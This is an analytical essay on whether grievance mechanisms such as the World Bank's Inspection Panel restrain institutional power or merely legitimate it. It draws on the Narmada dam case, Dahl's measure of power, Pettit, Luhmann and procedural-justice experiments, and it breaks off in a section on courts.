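# Do Grievance Mechanisms Restrain Power or Only Legitimate It?

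## What grievance mechanisms are and what the critics charge

Governments, companies and international organisations often have grievance mechanisms, which are formal channels outside the courts for complaints from the people they affect. The institution usually sets up the mechanism itself. Examples include ombudsmen, inspection panels, petition offices and appeal boards. "Complaint channel" is a broader term for any standing procedure through which people affected by an institution can object to what it did.

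Defenders of grievance mechanisms say they restrain power, because officials decide more carefully when the people they might harm can hold them to account. Critics answer that the mechanisms mostly make an institution look accountable while it goes on making decisions as before. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, the first body of its kind at an international lender, illustrates the dispute, because protesters forced the Bank to create it and the Bank has gained credit for it ever since.

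### How the Narmada protests produced the Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank approved a $450 million loan to India for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River, according to the chronology in PBS's *The Damned* (2003). People in the path of the dam organised against it through Narmada Bachao Andolan ("Save the Narmada River Movement"), which brought farmers and indigenous communities together with environmental and human rights activists. Growing pressure led the Bank's president to commission an independent review under Bradford Morse. In June 1992 Morse told reporters that the project had gone ahead without the data needed to assess its effects and that nobody had properly consulted the people affected, according to an internal World Bank memo, *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992).

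In October Morse and his fellow reviewer Thomas Berger wrote to the Bank's president to complain that its directors were getting a misleading account of the review's findings. The Bank decided to continue lending anyway, Down To Earth's *World Bank to continue aid* reported. By then the campaign had spread well beyond India. A full-page advertisement against the dam, reproduced in the Inspection Panel's history of itself (2018), ran in the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. American environmental groups demanded a permanent independent body, with access to all the Bank's documents, to investigate appeals from affected people, according to Down To Earth's *Wanted*.

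In 1993 the Bank cancelled the Narmada loan. It had never before ended an agreement on environmental or resettlement grounds, according to *Muddy waters*, an account of the struggle inside the Bank. The Bank's directors created the Inspection Panel on 22 September that year. Eveline Herfkens, then the Dutch director, later said that after Narmada there was "no way to avoid" it.

Dustin Schäfer, who wrote a doctorate on the Panel and works for the German campaign group Urgewald, calls it a political concession extracted from the Bank by devastated communities. In the same article, the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), he also writes that the Panel's survival gave the Bank "a credible claim to legitimacy" before a sceptical public. Most of the dispute over grievance mechanisms is about how those two judgements fit together.

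### How the Panel handles a complaint

The Panel has three members, each serving a single five-year term. The Bank's president nominates them, and the Board of Executive Directors, which represents the member governments, appoints them. A resolution that the World Bank (2025) adopted in March gives them some protection from the staff they investigate. Only the Board can remove them, and only for cause. Former Bank staff must wait two years before joining the Panel, and members may not work for the World Bank Group afterwards.

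A complaint must come from two or more people in the borrowing country who claim that a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank failed to follow its own policies. A local representative may act for them, but a foreign one may do so only in exceptional cases and with the Board's agreement. Someone must first have raised the problem with management, meaning the staff who run the Bank's operations. For projects approved since September 2020, complaints must be filed no later than fifteen months after the loan closes. Complaints about procurement are not eligible.

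Admission takes several weeks even without delays. Under its current Operating Procedures, the Inspection Panel (2025) has fifteen business days to register a complaint, ask for more information or reject it. Management then has twenty-one business days to respond by showing that it followed the rules, admitting that it did not, or attributing the failure to the borrower or other outside causes. The Panel has another twenty-one business days to decide whether to recommend an investigation. It may decline even when a complaint meets every technical criterion, for instance if management has already offered adequate remedial steps.

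The Panel needs the Board's approval to open an investigation. Accountability Counsel (2021), which supports complainants, objected that this requirement departs from standard practice at other accountability mechanisms. Under the resolution, however, when the Panel recommends an investigation, the directors must authorise it without judging the merits and may discuss only the technical criteria. In April 2026 the Board approved an investigation of a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and accepted the Panel's advice not to investigate a forest emissions project in Indonesia, according to the Inspection Panel's *News*.

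After the Board gives its approval, a separate Dispute Resolution Service offers the complainants and the borrowing government mediated negotiation. If they accept, the Panel waits for up to a year, or eighteen months with an extension. A signed agreement closes the case on the matters it covers, and the Panel makes no finding on whether the Bank broke its rules. If the parties refuse mediation or fail to agree, the Panel investigates whether the Bank followed its own rules, a process called compliance review.

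Investigators may see the Bank's records and interview its staff, but they need the borrowing government's consent to work in the country. They have no authority to delay or stop the project while they work. Their findings are limited to whether the Bank seriously failed to observe its policies and whether that failure caused, wholly or partly, the harm in the complaint. They measure harm against what would have happened without the project, so a family that was promised a better life but got the same life it would have had anyway does not count as harmed. If the Panel concludes that the harm had some other cause, it must say so without analysing the harm.

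The Panel's role nearly ends once it sends its findings to the Board and the president. It has "no mandate to make recommendations", according to the World Bank Group task force's *Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms* (2026), a draft written for the Boards. Management, which the Panel has just investigated, has six weeks to write the action plan. It must consult the affected people and agree with the borrower on any actions that need the borrower's help. The Panel may tell the Board whether the consultation was adequate, but the Board may not ask its opinion of the rest of the plan. Before the Board meets, complainants have two working days to read the full report in the Bank's country office. They must first sign a confidentiality agreement and may not make copies. The Bank publishes the report after the meeting. The Board approves or rejects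 the plan, and management monitors its own progress. The directors may add independent verification, which the resolution describes as a "reassurance tool for avoiding reputational risks".

Few complaints to the Inspection Panel reach an investigation. The Panel's *Cases Receipt* records 192 cases to date from 58 countries, of which the Panel has registered 133 and investigated 43, a little over a fifth of the total. The Panel also receives few new requests, with eight in fiscal year 2025 according to its *News & Visuals*. These figures measure how much the procedure is used, not what complainants gained from it.

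The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) does similar work for the Bank's private-sector arms, the International Finance Corporation, which invests in companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investments. It reviews compliance and helps resolve disputes. Unlike the Panel, it can start an investigation without the Board's approval and make recommendations. The Panel and the CAO still work under their own rules, although the World Bank (2026) announced in June that its Boards had approved merging them.

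### How a complaint channel differs from its neighbours

Complaint channels are easy to confuse with other ways of challenging those in power. Four questions distinguish them: who may use the procedure, who decides, what is binding, and who pays. The answers below describe the usual case, though individual institutions vary.

| | Who may use it | Who decides | What binds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
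| Complaint channel | People the institution affects, including those with no vote in it | An office of the institution, often with its governing body above it | Usually nothing, until the institution accepts the result | The institution funds the office; complainants carry their own costs |
| Court | Parties with legal standing | A judge independent of both sides | A judgment that the state enforces | The public funds the court; parties pay their lawyers |
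| Election | Eligible voters | The voters | The choice of who governs, though seldom any particular policy | The public, parties and candidates |
| Consultation | Whoever the institution invites, usually before it decides | The institution | At most a duty to listen | The institution; participants give their time |
| Whistleblower line | Mainly insiders and others who know of misconduct | Investigators acting for the institution | Sanctions against the wrongdoer | The institution |

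The Panel fits the first row closely. A villager in a borrowing country can use it without having a vote in the Bank, which is its great advantage over an election. Its great weakness compared with a court is that a finding in the villager's favour obliges nobody to pay compensation. Complaining is also costly. The Bank funds the Panel, but the 2025 resolution rules out money or technical help for people who want to complain. The task force found that many potential complainants do not know the Bank backs the project, and that borrowers have no duty to tell them the Panel exists.

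A whistleblower line differs from a grievance mechanism mainly in whom it protects. The Bank has a separate system for reporting fraud and corruption in the projects it finances. It received 4,268 complaints in fiscal 2025, 371 of them actionable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That system protects the Bank's money. Complainants to the Panel accuse the Bank itself of wrongdoing, so the Bank has a far less obvious interest in hearing them.

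### The critics' argument

Put in steps, the case against grievance mechanisms runs as follows.

1. Complaint channels absorb dissent. They draw opposition into a procedure where it costs the institution less than it would outside.
2. They individualise structural harm. Harm that follows from an institution's rules, aims or position comes out of the procedure as a lapse in a particular case.
3. The institution's decisions stay the same.
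4. The institution gains legitimacy all the same, because people see a place to complain and conclude that it answers for what it does.

Therefore complaint channels legitimate power and do not restrain it.

The Panel's rules lend some support to each of the first three premises. On absorption, a dispute that once filled newspaper pages now moves through registration, response and eligibility stages, and the Panel and management are both supposed to decline media contacts while an investigation is open. Complainants can still protest, and finding out whether they stop would require evidence of their behaviour, not just the rules.

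The text better supports the second premise. The Panel tests conduct against the Bank's own policies, so if staff follow a policy fully and the policy itself causes harm, there is no violation to find. The resolution even bars the Panel from using its advisory work to comment on the merits of a policy. Still, "individualise" is imprecise, because the Panel hears only groups. The procedure narrows a grievance to one project and the rules that applied to it.

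A body that cannot halt a project, recommend a remedy or write the action plan has little formal power over decisions. But formal power is a poor guide to influence, because a published finding that the Bank broke its own rules may sway directors who would have ignored a petition. Only the record of outcomes can show how often that happens.

Supporters of the mechanisms share only one of the critics' claims, that the mechanisms confer legitimacy. In *The World Bank Inspection Panel and International Human Rights Law*, a student law clinic at New York University credits the Panel with bolstering the Bank's legitimacy, and adds that courts take account of an adequate internal mechanism when they uphold an international organisation's immunity from suit. Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson, who speak for communities harmed by development projects, write in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency”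 is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that such mechanisms legitimise the lenders' operations. Neither piece presents this as a criticism. The task force even counts legitimacy, which it takes to include the trust of participants, among its seven tests of whether a mechanism works. A critic would reply that people can trust a procedure that changes nothing, and none of the seven tests covers what the Bank would have decided without the mechanism.

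The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the claim that decisions stay the same. If an institution gains legitimacy because a channel restrains it, that legitimacy is deserved. Absorption complicates this, because a channel might change some decisions and still leave the institution freer than before if it drew off protest that would have changed more. The Narmada campaign, for example, ended a loan, which the Panel has no power to order.

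Defenders begin with the people who complain. A family displaced by a dam has no vote in the World Bank and, given the Bank's immunities, little prospect in court. Without the Panel, its only recourse may be a letter to the office that approved the dam. The Panel lets outsiders have independent investigators examine the Bank's files and present published findings to its directors. *Demanding Accountability*, a 2003 book by activists and academics, judged the Panel "remarkably autonomous" and credited it with cancelled projects and higher compensation, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New book examines key Bank accountability mechanism*. *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, a May 2026 article by Danny Bradlow and David Hunter, is more guarded and speaks of "mixed success". Both men helped found the Panel and want it stronger. Many of the Bank's harshest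 opponents also want to keep the Panel. In Urgewald's *We Fear the Demise of Accountability at the World Bank Group* (2026), an open statement issued before the merger vote, campaigners pleaded with the Bank's shareholders to preserve its function. Defenders can also ask why, if the Panel is only for show, management has never fully accepted it in more than thirty years, as Schäfer reports.

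## What it means for a complaint channel to restrain power

Critics who claim that decisions stay the same are comparing what the institution decides when people can complain through the channel with what it would have decided without the channel. Restraint is the difference between the two. An institution may pay compensation, publish findings and apologise without being restrained in this sense, if it would have done all of that anyway.

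The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), measured power in the same way. A pedestrian who orders American drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power. Dahl calculated the amount by subtracting the probability of an outcome without the attempt to influence it from the probability with it. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance when he does not, the appeal gives him a power of 0.3 over that vote.

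### A formula for restraint

A complaint channel bears on many decisions, some much weightier than others, so its restraint is a sum over all of them:

R = Σ s × (p − q)

For each decision, s is what is at stake for the people affected, p is the probability that the institution changes the decision in their favour when the channel exists, and q is that probability without the channel.

It is easy to set q too low, because people without a complaint channel may still march, sue or call a newspaper, and q has to include whatever those efforts would have achieved. A channel can therefore have negative restraint. If a protest had a 0.5 chance of stopping a dam, and the protesters give it up for a complaint with a 0.2 chance, the channel has lowered the chance of stopping the dam by 0.3. A channel also has negative restraint on a decision if fear of complaints leads officials to drop a project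 that would have helped people. Dahl allowed for negative power too. His example was a boy who goes swimming because his father asked him to stay home and mow the lawn.

The stakes are harder to measure. Dahl could make ten students turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought nobody could say who had more power without an arbitrary decision about how to weigh exams against parking. Similarly, no natural unit covers both a flooded field and a lost job. The formula works best for channels that deal with similar decisions, because any total across unlike decisions depends on somebody's judgement of what each is worth. Researchers can seldom apply Dahl's own measure exactly, but he defended it because it shows where the measures they do use go wrong, and the same defence applies to this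 formula.

### What a channel can change

Restraint takes four forms, which differ in how many people they reach and how easily an outsider can see them.

A complaint can win a remedy for a particular harm, such as land to replace a field that a family lost. It can also stop a project or force a redesign, which protects everyone in the project's path, including people who never complained. If it changes a rule, it affects every later decision made under that rule. A new resettlement rule that spares each of 10,000 households 0.1 units of harm prevents 1,000 units in total, twice as much as 100 remedies worth 5 units each would repair. The prospect of complaints can also deter officials from decisions they would otherwise have made. Deterrence may well be the largest of these four effects, but it leaves almost no evidence.

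A commitment is an explicit promise of corrective action, and it counts only to the extent that the institution keeps it. If an institution promises houses to a hundred families and each family has a 50% chance of getting one, the promise counts as about fifty houses.

### Accountability, reasons and goodwill

People often confuse accountability with restraint. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) defines accountability as the right of some people to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Information and sanctions are necessary but not sufficient, because both sides must also accept the standards and each other's authority.

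The World Bank's Inspection Panel can judge the Bank against such standards, but any sanction has to come from the Board or from the public, whose opinion of the Bank may fall. Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, with penalties that include loss of office, smaller budgets, more expensive capital and a worse reputation. A penalty restrains an institution only if the institution would lose more from it than from giving way.

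It also matters who can penalise officials. Grant and Keohane describe a delegation model, in which officials answer to those who gave them their powers, and a participation model, in which they answer to those their decisions affect. The World Bank is quite accountable under the delegation model. Its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign after he severely antagonised the United States government. A villager displaced by a dam has no such power over the Bank's staff. An institution can therefore be firmly accountable to its funders while the people it harms do not restrain it at all.

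A duty to give reasons is weaker still. The republican tradition in philosophy regards power as arbitrary unless the people subject to it can contest it effectively. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in this tradition, compares citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004). The people as a whole act as authors of policy through elections, while individuals and groups act as editors by challenging decisions that serve a faction and that no commonly accepted reason supports. They can do so through courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and public protest, but they need some prospect of success.

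When officials record their reasons, people have something to argue against. Pettit treats recorded reasons as a precondition of contestation, along with a shared stock of acceptable reasons and enough trust in the bodies that judge the challenges. But a ministry that must explain every refusal may just get better at writing explanations. The duty to explain restrains the ministry only if it drops some decisions because it cannot defend them.

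Generosity is easy to tell apart from restraint in theory. A generous institution would have paid without the channel, so the difference between p and q is zero.

Responsiveness is a harder case. Suppose a roads agency moves a route after farmers complain, because it did not know the road would cut through their fields and never wanted it to. A survey might have revealed the same problem, in which case the complaint channel added nothing. If the farmers had no other way to reach the agency, the channel did change the decision, and the change counts as a gain under the formula. But that gain depends on the agency's wish to help. A record made up entirely of such cases is little evidence of whether the channel would restrain an agency that understood the harm and wanted to go ahead anyway.

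### A worked example

In this invented example, two channels each receive 100 complaints a year, and the institution always complies when a complaint succeeds. Channel A handles small matters such as billing errors, while Channel B handles objections to large projects.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 100 | 100 |
| Stake in each complaint | 1 unit | 20 units |
| Complaints upheld | 60 | 5 |
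| Upheld complaints that the institution would have conceded anyway | 50 | 0 |
| Decisions the channel changed | 10 | 5 |
| Restraint | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 20 = 100 |

Channel A upholds twelve times as many complaints as Channel B but restrains power only a tenth as much. Most of the complaints it upholds end in refunds that the complainants would have obtained by writing a polite letter.

The ranking does not depend much on the exact numbers. If the institution would have conceded none of Channel A's 60 successes, A's restraint would rise to 60, still less than B's. With A at 10, Channel B falls behind only if each of its complaints is worth less than 2 units, or if the institution would have conceded all five of its successes anyway. The last condition is the main worry in practice, because nobody observes what the institution would have conceded, and a critic and a defender can disagree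 about all five cases.

### Deterrence and silence

The table leaves out the harmful decisions that a channel deters. Accountability mechanisms always operate after the fact, as Grant and Keohane point out, but the expectation of a sanction can deter an abuse beforehand. Suppose Channel B's institution is considering ten more projects, each of which would harm local people by 20 units, and the expectation of complaints raises the probability that officials drop each project from 0.1 to 0.4. Deterrence adds 10 × 20 × 0.3, or 60 units, to B's restraint, which rises from 100 to 160.

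None of the extra 60 would appear in the channel's annual report. If deterrence worked perfectly, the report would contain no justified complaints.

Pettit draws a similar distinction with his newspaper editors. They have interventional control when they reject or amend an article, which corresponds to a successful complaint, and inhibitory control when writers censor themselves in advance, which corresponds to deterrence. Editors also have virtual control over an article they leave alone, because they could have stepped in and so share responsibility for it. The formula is narrower than Pettit's idea of control because it includes virtual control only when that control changes someone's decision.

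Deterrence makes a low number of complaints very hard to interpret. Officials may have behaved well because they feared complaints, or for reasons unrelated to the channel. Or they may have behaved badly while the people they harmed kept quiet because they feared reprisals, did not know about the channel or believed complaining was useless. The small number of requests that reach the Inspection Panel is compatible with any of these explanations, or a mixture of them. A rise in complaints is also hard to interpret, since it can result from worse conduct or from greater trust in the channel.

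### Statistics that prove little

The share of complaints upheld has another defect besides the one in the worked example. Complaints that reach a decision are not a fair sample of all grievances. Legal scholars have studied the same problem in the courts since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that go to trial are neither random nor representative. They also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whatever the law required, as Klerman and Lee (2025) recount in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Most other models of litigation do not support the 50% figure, but nearly all of them support the point about selection, as does a large body of evidence.

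The share of complaints upheld may fall even as a complaint channel restrains managers more. If an ombudsman becomes tougher, managers have more reason to settle strong complaints early, so only the doubtful ones reach a decision.

User satisfaction is a misleading measure for a different reason. Pettit cites research by Tom Tyler and his associates, who found that the more impartial people think an adjudication process is, the more content they are with it, whether or not they like the result. A courteous and even-handed office could therefore satisfy many people without changing the outcome of their cases.

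Another popular measure is the share of an office's recommendations that the institution accepts. Its main weakness is that an ombudsman who recommends only what managers already mean to do will have a perfect acceptance rate. Dahl met the same problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence. They measured how much the Senate's chance of passing a bill differed according to whether a given senator voted for or against it. Dahl realised that a senator with no influence who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would rank first. He called this the problem of the chameleon.

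### Evidence that would discriminate

To distinguish a chameleon, who sides with the expected winner, from someone who influences the outcome, a researcher needs to know what each side wanted before the decision. Dahl lacked this information because the Senate recorded votes but did not systematically record senators' earlier positions. Complaint procedures sometimes provide it. At the World Bank, management's response to a complaint puts its position on record early. If management insists that it resettled everyone properly and the Bank later pays for new houses, the Bank has acted against a preference that management had already declared.

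Such reversals are among the best evidence of restraint in individual cases, but they are not conclusive. A protest or a change of government while the complaint was pending may have caused the reversal. An institution that knows outsiders are counting its reversals can also announce a harsh plan intending to abandon it later.

Another approach is to compare institutions that have a channel with similar ones that do not. Ranjit Lall (2025), in *Making Global Governance Accountable*, collected data on 52 international institutions from 1960 to 2018. His index of redress gives an institution one point for having a complaint mechanism and another for each of four safeguards: independence, confidentiality, protection from retaliation, and monitoring of remedies. The World Bank has a strong mechanism, while the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization have none.

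The Panel does not explain every difference between the Bank and the Fund. The two do different work, and institutions do not acquire complaint mechanisms at random. Lall studied these mechanisms together with others, including transparency policies and evaluation offices. He found that institutions adopt more of them when many international campaign groups work on the same issues, and that the link is stronger when member governments find the institution's work hard to monitor. Those campaign groups might have changed the Bank's decisions even without the Panel.

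A researcher can instead compare one institution's conduct before and after it adopts a channel. This keeps the institution the same but can't separate the channel's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. For instance, after the scandal over the Narmada dam, the development banks widely adopted policies on access to information as well as complaint mechanisms. Better conduct in the late 1990s could have resulted from either, or from the scandal itself.

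A better method combines the two comparisons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that harmful projects fall from 30 to 20 in every hundred at a bank that adopts a channel, and from 30 to 26 over the same years at a similar bank that does not. The first bank has 10 fewer harmful projects per hundred, but it would probably have had 4 fewer anyway, which leaves 6 to attribute to the channel. This method includes deterrence because it counts harmful projects rather than complaints. It still fails if campaigners increased their pressure on the first bank in the year it adopted the channel, and Lall's findings suggest that this may happen often. He cites several studies, including one of information appeals in aid agencies, as evidence that accountability mechanisms can improve results by giving officials a reason to follow their institution's own policies more closely.

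### A ruler who always yields

Imagine a ruler who has granted every petition for twenty years and would not have heard of the grievances without his petition office. The office scores very high on the formula, because petitions changed decisions that would otherwise have stood. Yet it seems odd to call the ruler restrained when he could stop granting petitions tomorrow without any consequence to himself.

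Pettit (2013) argues in *Democratic control* that the people control a government only if their influence is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. The petitions are efficacious, but they work only while the ruler is willing to act on them, so they fail Pettit's test. Republicans make the same point with the example of a slave who may do as he likes, but only because his kind master lets him.

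The formula can meet part of this objection if the sum includes the ruler's future decisions. He was willing to give way in every case from the past twenty years, but there may be future cases in which he is not, and in those the petition office makes no difference. Suppose each year begins with a one-in-ten chance that he, or a successor, stops granting petitions for good. Then petitions can be expected to work in only about six of the next ten years. The office has done a lot of good, but we should expect it to do much less in the future than its record suggests.

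The answer changes if stopping would harm the ruler. Perhaps he publishes his replies and his subjects have come to rely on them, so that a refusal would lead to protests or make his officials less willing to obey. The petition office would then restrain him insofar as it makes refusals visible and gives people an occasion to object together. A law that he could not repeal alone would restrain him more reliably.

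Some of the disagreement with Pettit remains. If the ruler were certain never to change his mind, his office would get the highest score under the formula, but Pettit would still object that the ruler's subjects depend on his will. The formula measures what happens to decisions, while Pettit also cares about the standing of the people subject to them. In practice, nobody can be certain what a ruler will want in the future. Twenty years of granted petitions would look the same whether or not he was free to refuse them, and outsiders would find out only when he wanted to refuse one.

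## What it means for a complaint channel to legitimate power

The ruler's petition office informs him of his subjects' grievances, but it may also lead them to believe that he has a right to rule them because he hears their complaints. The critics' fourth premise, that an institution gains legitimacy from a complaint channel even when its decisions stay the same, concerns this second effect. "Legitimacy" has two senses. An institution has perceived legitimacy when people believe it has the right to rule or decide, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. Legitimation is whatever raises perceived legitimacy, whether or not it is deserved.

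The sociologist Max Weber wrote about perceived legitimacy. To explain why people obey, he classified governments by the beliefs that sustain them, such as a belief in tradition or in the legality of the rules. On his account, even a dreadful government is legitimate if its subjects believe in it.

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled justify those rules, and that the ruled express consent through their actions. In his view, actions such as swearing allegiance or joining negotiations can confer legitimacy whatever the participants privately think, because the powerful can point to them in front of third parties. In the same way, a villager who files a furious complaint may help a bank show outsiders that villagers use its complaint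 procedures.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) sets out what international institutions must do to deserve support. Among other things, they must not persistently violate basic human rights, must do better than the feasible alternatives, must keep to their own procedures and goals, and must let outsiders learn enough to contest how they work. A complaint channel can help with the last two. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, for example, investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies and publishes its findings.

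### When legitimation is a fault

A channel can therefore raise both kinds of legitimacy. A rise in perceived legitimacy is a fault only when people come to believe in an institution more than it deserves. Suppose four banks adopt complaint channels and somebody could score both kinds of legitimacy from 0 to 10.

| | Normative legitimacy, before and after | Perceived legitimacy, before and after | Excess of belief afterwards |
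|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 4, then 6 | 4, then 6 | 0 |
| Bank B | 4, then 4 | 4, then 7 | 3 |
| Bank C | 7, then 7 | 4, then 6 | −1 |
| Bank D | 4, then 6 | 4, then 9 | 3 |

People think better of all four banks afterwards, so critics can't make a case against any of them just by showing that belief has risen. The critics have Bank B in mind. Bank C was better than its reputation, and its channel has made public opinion of it more accurate. Bank D is difficult for both sides because its channel does real good but leaves the public as misled as Bank B's does.

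Nobody can score an institution's legitimacy, since people disagree about what gives an institution the right to rule. Researchers can ask the narrower question of whether people would still believe an institution has that right if they knew how its complaint channel worked and what came of the complaints. If they would stop believing it, the institution has not earned their belief. A belief that would survive is some evidence in the institution's favour, though people who have never expected much from those in power may be content with very little.

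### Luhmann on acceptance without agreement

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described how official proceedings can get people to accept decisions without persuading them. His *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (1969) has not appeared in English, but *The Challenge of Stability* (Shulman 2023) describes it in detail. Luhmann thought that modern societies were too diverse to rest on agreement, and that it was unreasonable to expect people to judge the merits of every government decision. He therefore called a political system legitimate once people comply with its decisions, whatever they think of them.

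Luhmann's main example is the lawsuit, which he likened to a funnel. Both parties enter it because the outcome is uncertain and each hopes to win. By treating someone as a judge, they take on the role of litigants, who have to be consistent. Each statement limits what they can say later, so the dispute narrows as the case proceeds. A tenant who set out to denounce landlords in general may end up arguing about the date on a repair notice. By then the tenant's cause looks like one person's interest, and strangers have little reason to take it up.

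The losing side has also helped build the authority that ruled against it. By respecting the court's solemnity and arguing in terms of its rules, litigants perform what Shulman describes as "unpaid ceremonial labor", which makes the court harder to attack afterwards. They have also had to accept that their opponent could argue a case, so they can hardly claim that there was none to argue. Luhmann did not expect losers to agree with the verdict, and thought they could stay bitter as long as nobody joined them. Someone who kept complaining about a lost lawsuit would come to seem "an eccentric, a troublemaker", whom other people avoid.

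Other features of a trial protect the court. Few people attend, but the fact that anyone may do so reassures the public that the judges have nothing to hide. Legal rules also tend to require a certain decision when certain facts hold, so a judge can blame the rule for an unpopular result. An official told to make housing cheaper has no such excuse when rents go up. Finally, lawyers and others who meet in case after case have reason to stay on good terms, so they may blame a defeat on circumstances rather than accuse the court of bias.

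Luhmann's account partly applies to the Inspection Panel. A complainant who opposes a dam has to argue that the Bank broke a particular policy, and if the Bank complied, the Panel can point to the policy. Campaign groups that bring repeated complaints may also want to stay on good terms with the people who decide them. But Luhmann was writing about proceedings that end in, or contribute to, a binding decision, whereas a Panel finding binds nobody. Complainants the Panel turns away can keep protesting without defying any order. They are also harder to isolate because they complain in groups.

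Even where Luhmann is right, he gives little support to the fourth premise. In his account, losers comply because they have run out of allies, whether or not they believe that the institution answers for what it does. His theory is more relevant to the charge that complaint channels absorb dissent.

Luhmann's definition of legitimacy also has a serious weakness. If legitimacy just means compliance, an institution that everybody obeys is legitimate by definition, and nobody can ask whether it deserves to be. Shulman finds the definition unpersuasive, though he thinks Luhmann's explanation of why people comply is still instructive. Lehmann (2025), in *Sicher auf Sand*, reads Luhmann's book more sympathetically, as an account of how procedures make defeat acceptable by preserving the losers' dignity. On that reading, the losers get something of value even though they don't get the outcome they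 wanted.

Later research casts doubt on Luhmann's claim that procedures can legitimate decisions regardless of what participants think of them. *Legitimation durch Verfahren – was bleibt* ("what remains") draws on that research to argue that a procedure must seem fair to legitimate anything, and that people judge its fairness largely by how officials behave.

### Experiments on voice

Psychologists call the chance to put one's views to a decision-maker "voice". The best-known experiment on whether voice matters only if it can influence the decision is in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley. An experimenter set a goal for 179 undergraduates working on a scheduling task. Some students could give their opinion of the goal before the experimenter decided on it, others could do so only afterwards, and the rest had no say.

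The students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. The gap between the first two groups suggests that people care about influence. They also seem to care about something else, because students who spoke afterwards gave higher ratings than those who never spoke, even though their opinions could no longer affect the goal.

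This is good evidence for part of the critics' case, since it suggests that an institution can gain credit by listening to people after it has decided. It is much weaker evidence that the credit is undeserved. The students in the middle group knew that the decision came first, so they may have had no illusions about their influence and simply felt that the experimenter treated them with respect. A bank that gives a displaced family a courteous hearing deserves some credit for its courtesy, but the courtesy is no reason to think better of the decision to flood the family's land.

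People do seem to give the institution itself credit for good procedure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report earlier findings that satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the result seems fair, while opinions of the institution depend more on whether the procedure does. So a family might still resent the loss of its land but come to think better of the bank. That is close to what the fourth premise predicts.

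However, these studies cannot show that the family's new opinion is wrong. Brockner and Wiesenfeld say they study perceptions of justice, not "any objective definition" of it. The stakes in the 1990 experiment were also very low. Disliking a target for an afternoon's work is very different from losing a farm, and the students had no history with the experimenter that might have made them suspicious.

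### When voice backfires

Voice can also make people angrier, which psychologists call the frustration effect. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), Robert Folger and colleagues found that voice usually made people more content with a poor outcome. But when people learned that a peer also thought the outcome unfair, voice could lose that benefit and even add to their resentment.

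In a related study of real workplaces, *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel examined what they call pseudo voice. Managers offer pseudo voice when they ask for opinions they have no intention of considering. Employees who thought their managers were doing this spoke up less and had more conflict with their colleagues.

These results appear to contradict the 1990 experiment, in which voice helped even when it came too late. People probably react differently to a listener who cannot change the decision than to one who pretends he might. The students had no reason to think anyone was deceiving them. An employee whose manager consults him after secretly settling the matter has been tricked, and resents the deception as well as the decision.

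The frustration effect also helps explain why the isolation of losers was so important to Luhmann. A losing party who hears from nobody else may assume the result was fair enough, but one who belongs to a village, a union or a campaign will soon meet others who think it was not. A bank that hopes to gain legitimacy from empty hearings therefore takes a considerable risk when the complainants are organised and talk to each other, as the opponents of the Narmada dam did. The risk is smaller with people who know the channel exists but will never use it, such as newspaper readers in the countries that fund the bank, because they are much less likely to find out what came of a complaint.

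### Appeals against automated decisions

The laboratory results do not carry over reliably to appeals against decisions made by software. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several kinds of appeal against content moderation, the removal of posts and accounts that break a platform's rules. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, and none made people feel more in control.

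The researchers also read people's appeals. Many questioned not only the decision but also whether the platform should moderate such content at all, whether it should leave the job to software, and why it applied its rules so inconsistently. An appeal form that can only reverse a single decision offers little to people with such objections, which may be one reason it failed to win them over.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about a scenario in which an algorithm decided on loan applications. The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, which is encouraging for institutions. Human oversight of the algorithm had no detectable effect.

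The two experiments differ in so many ways that any explanation of their different results is partly a guess. People's existing opinions may be the reason, since many users already distrusted Facebook, while few people can have had strong feelings about a lender in a questionnaire. If so, a right of appeal would most improve the reputation of an institution people know little about, and least improve that of one they already dislike. Either way, the Facebook experiment shows that the fourth premise is not a general law, because an institution can set up a complaint channel and gain no perceived legitimacy from it among the people who might use it.

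### Courts that treat a procedure as proof

An institution may not need the good opinion of the people it affects if it can persuade the officials who have power over it that it handles complaints properly. A judge who believes this about a company may dismiss a case against it, and a regulator may investigate a different company.

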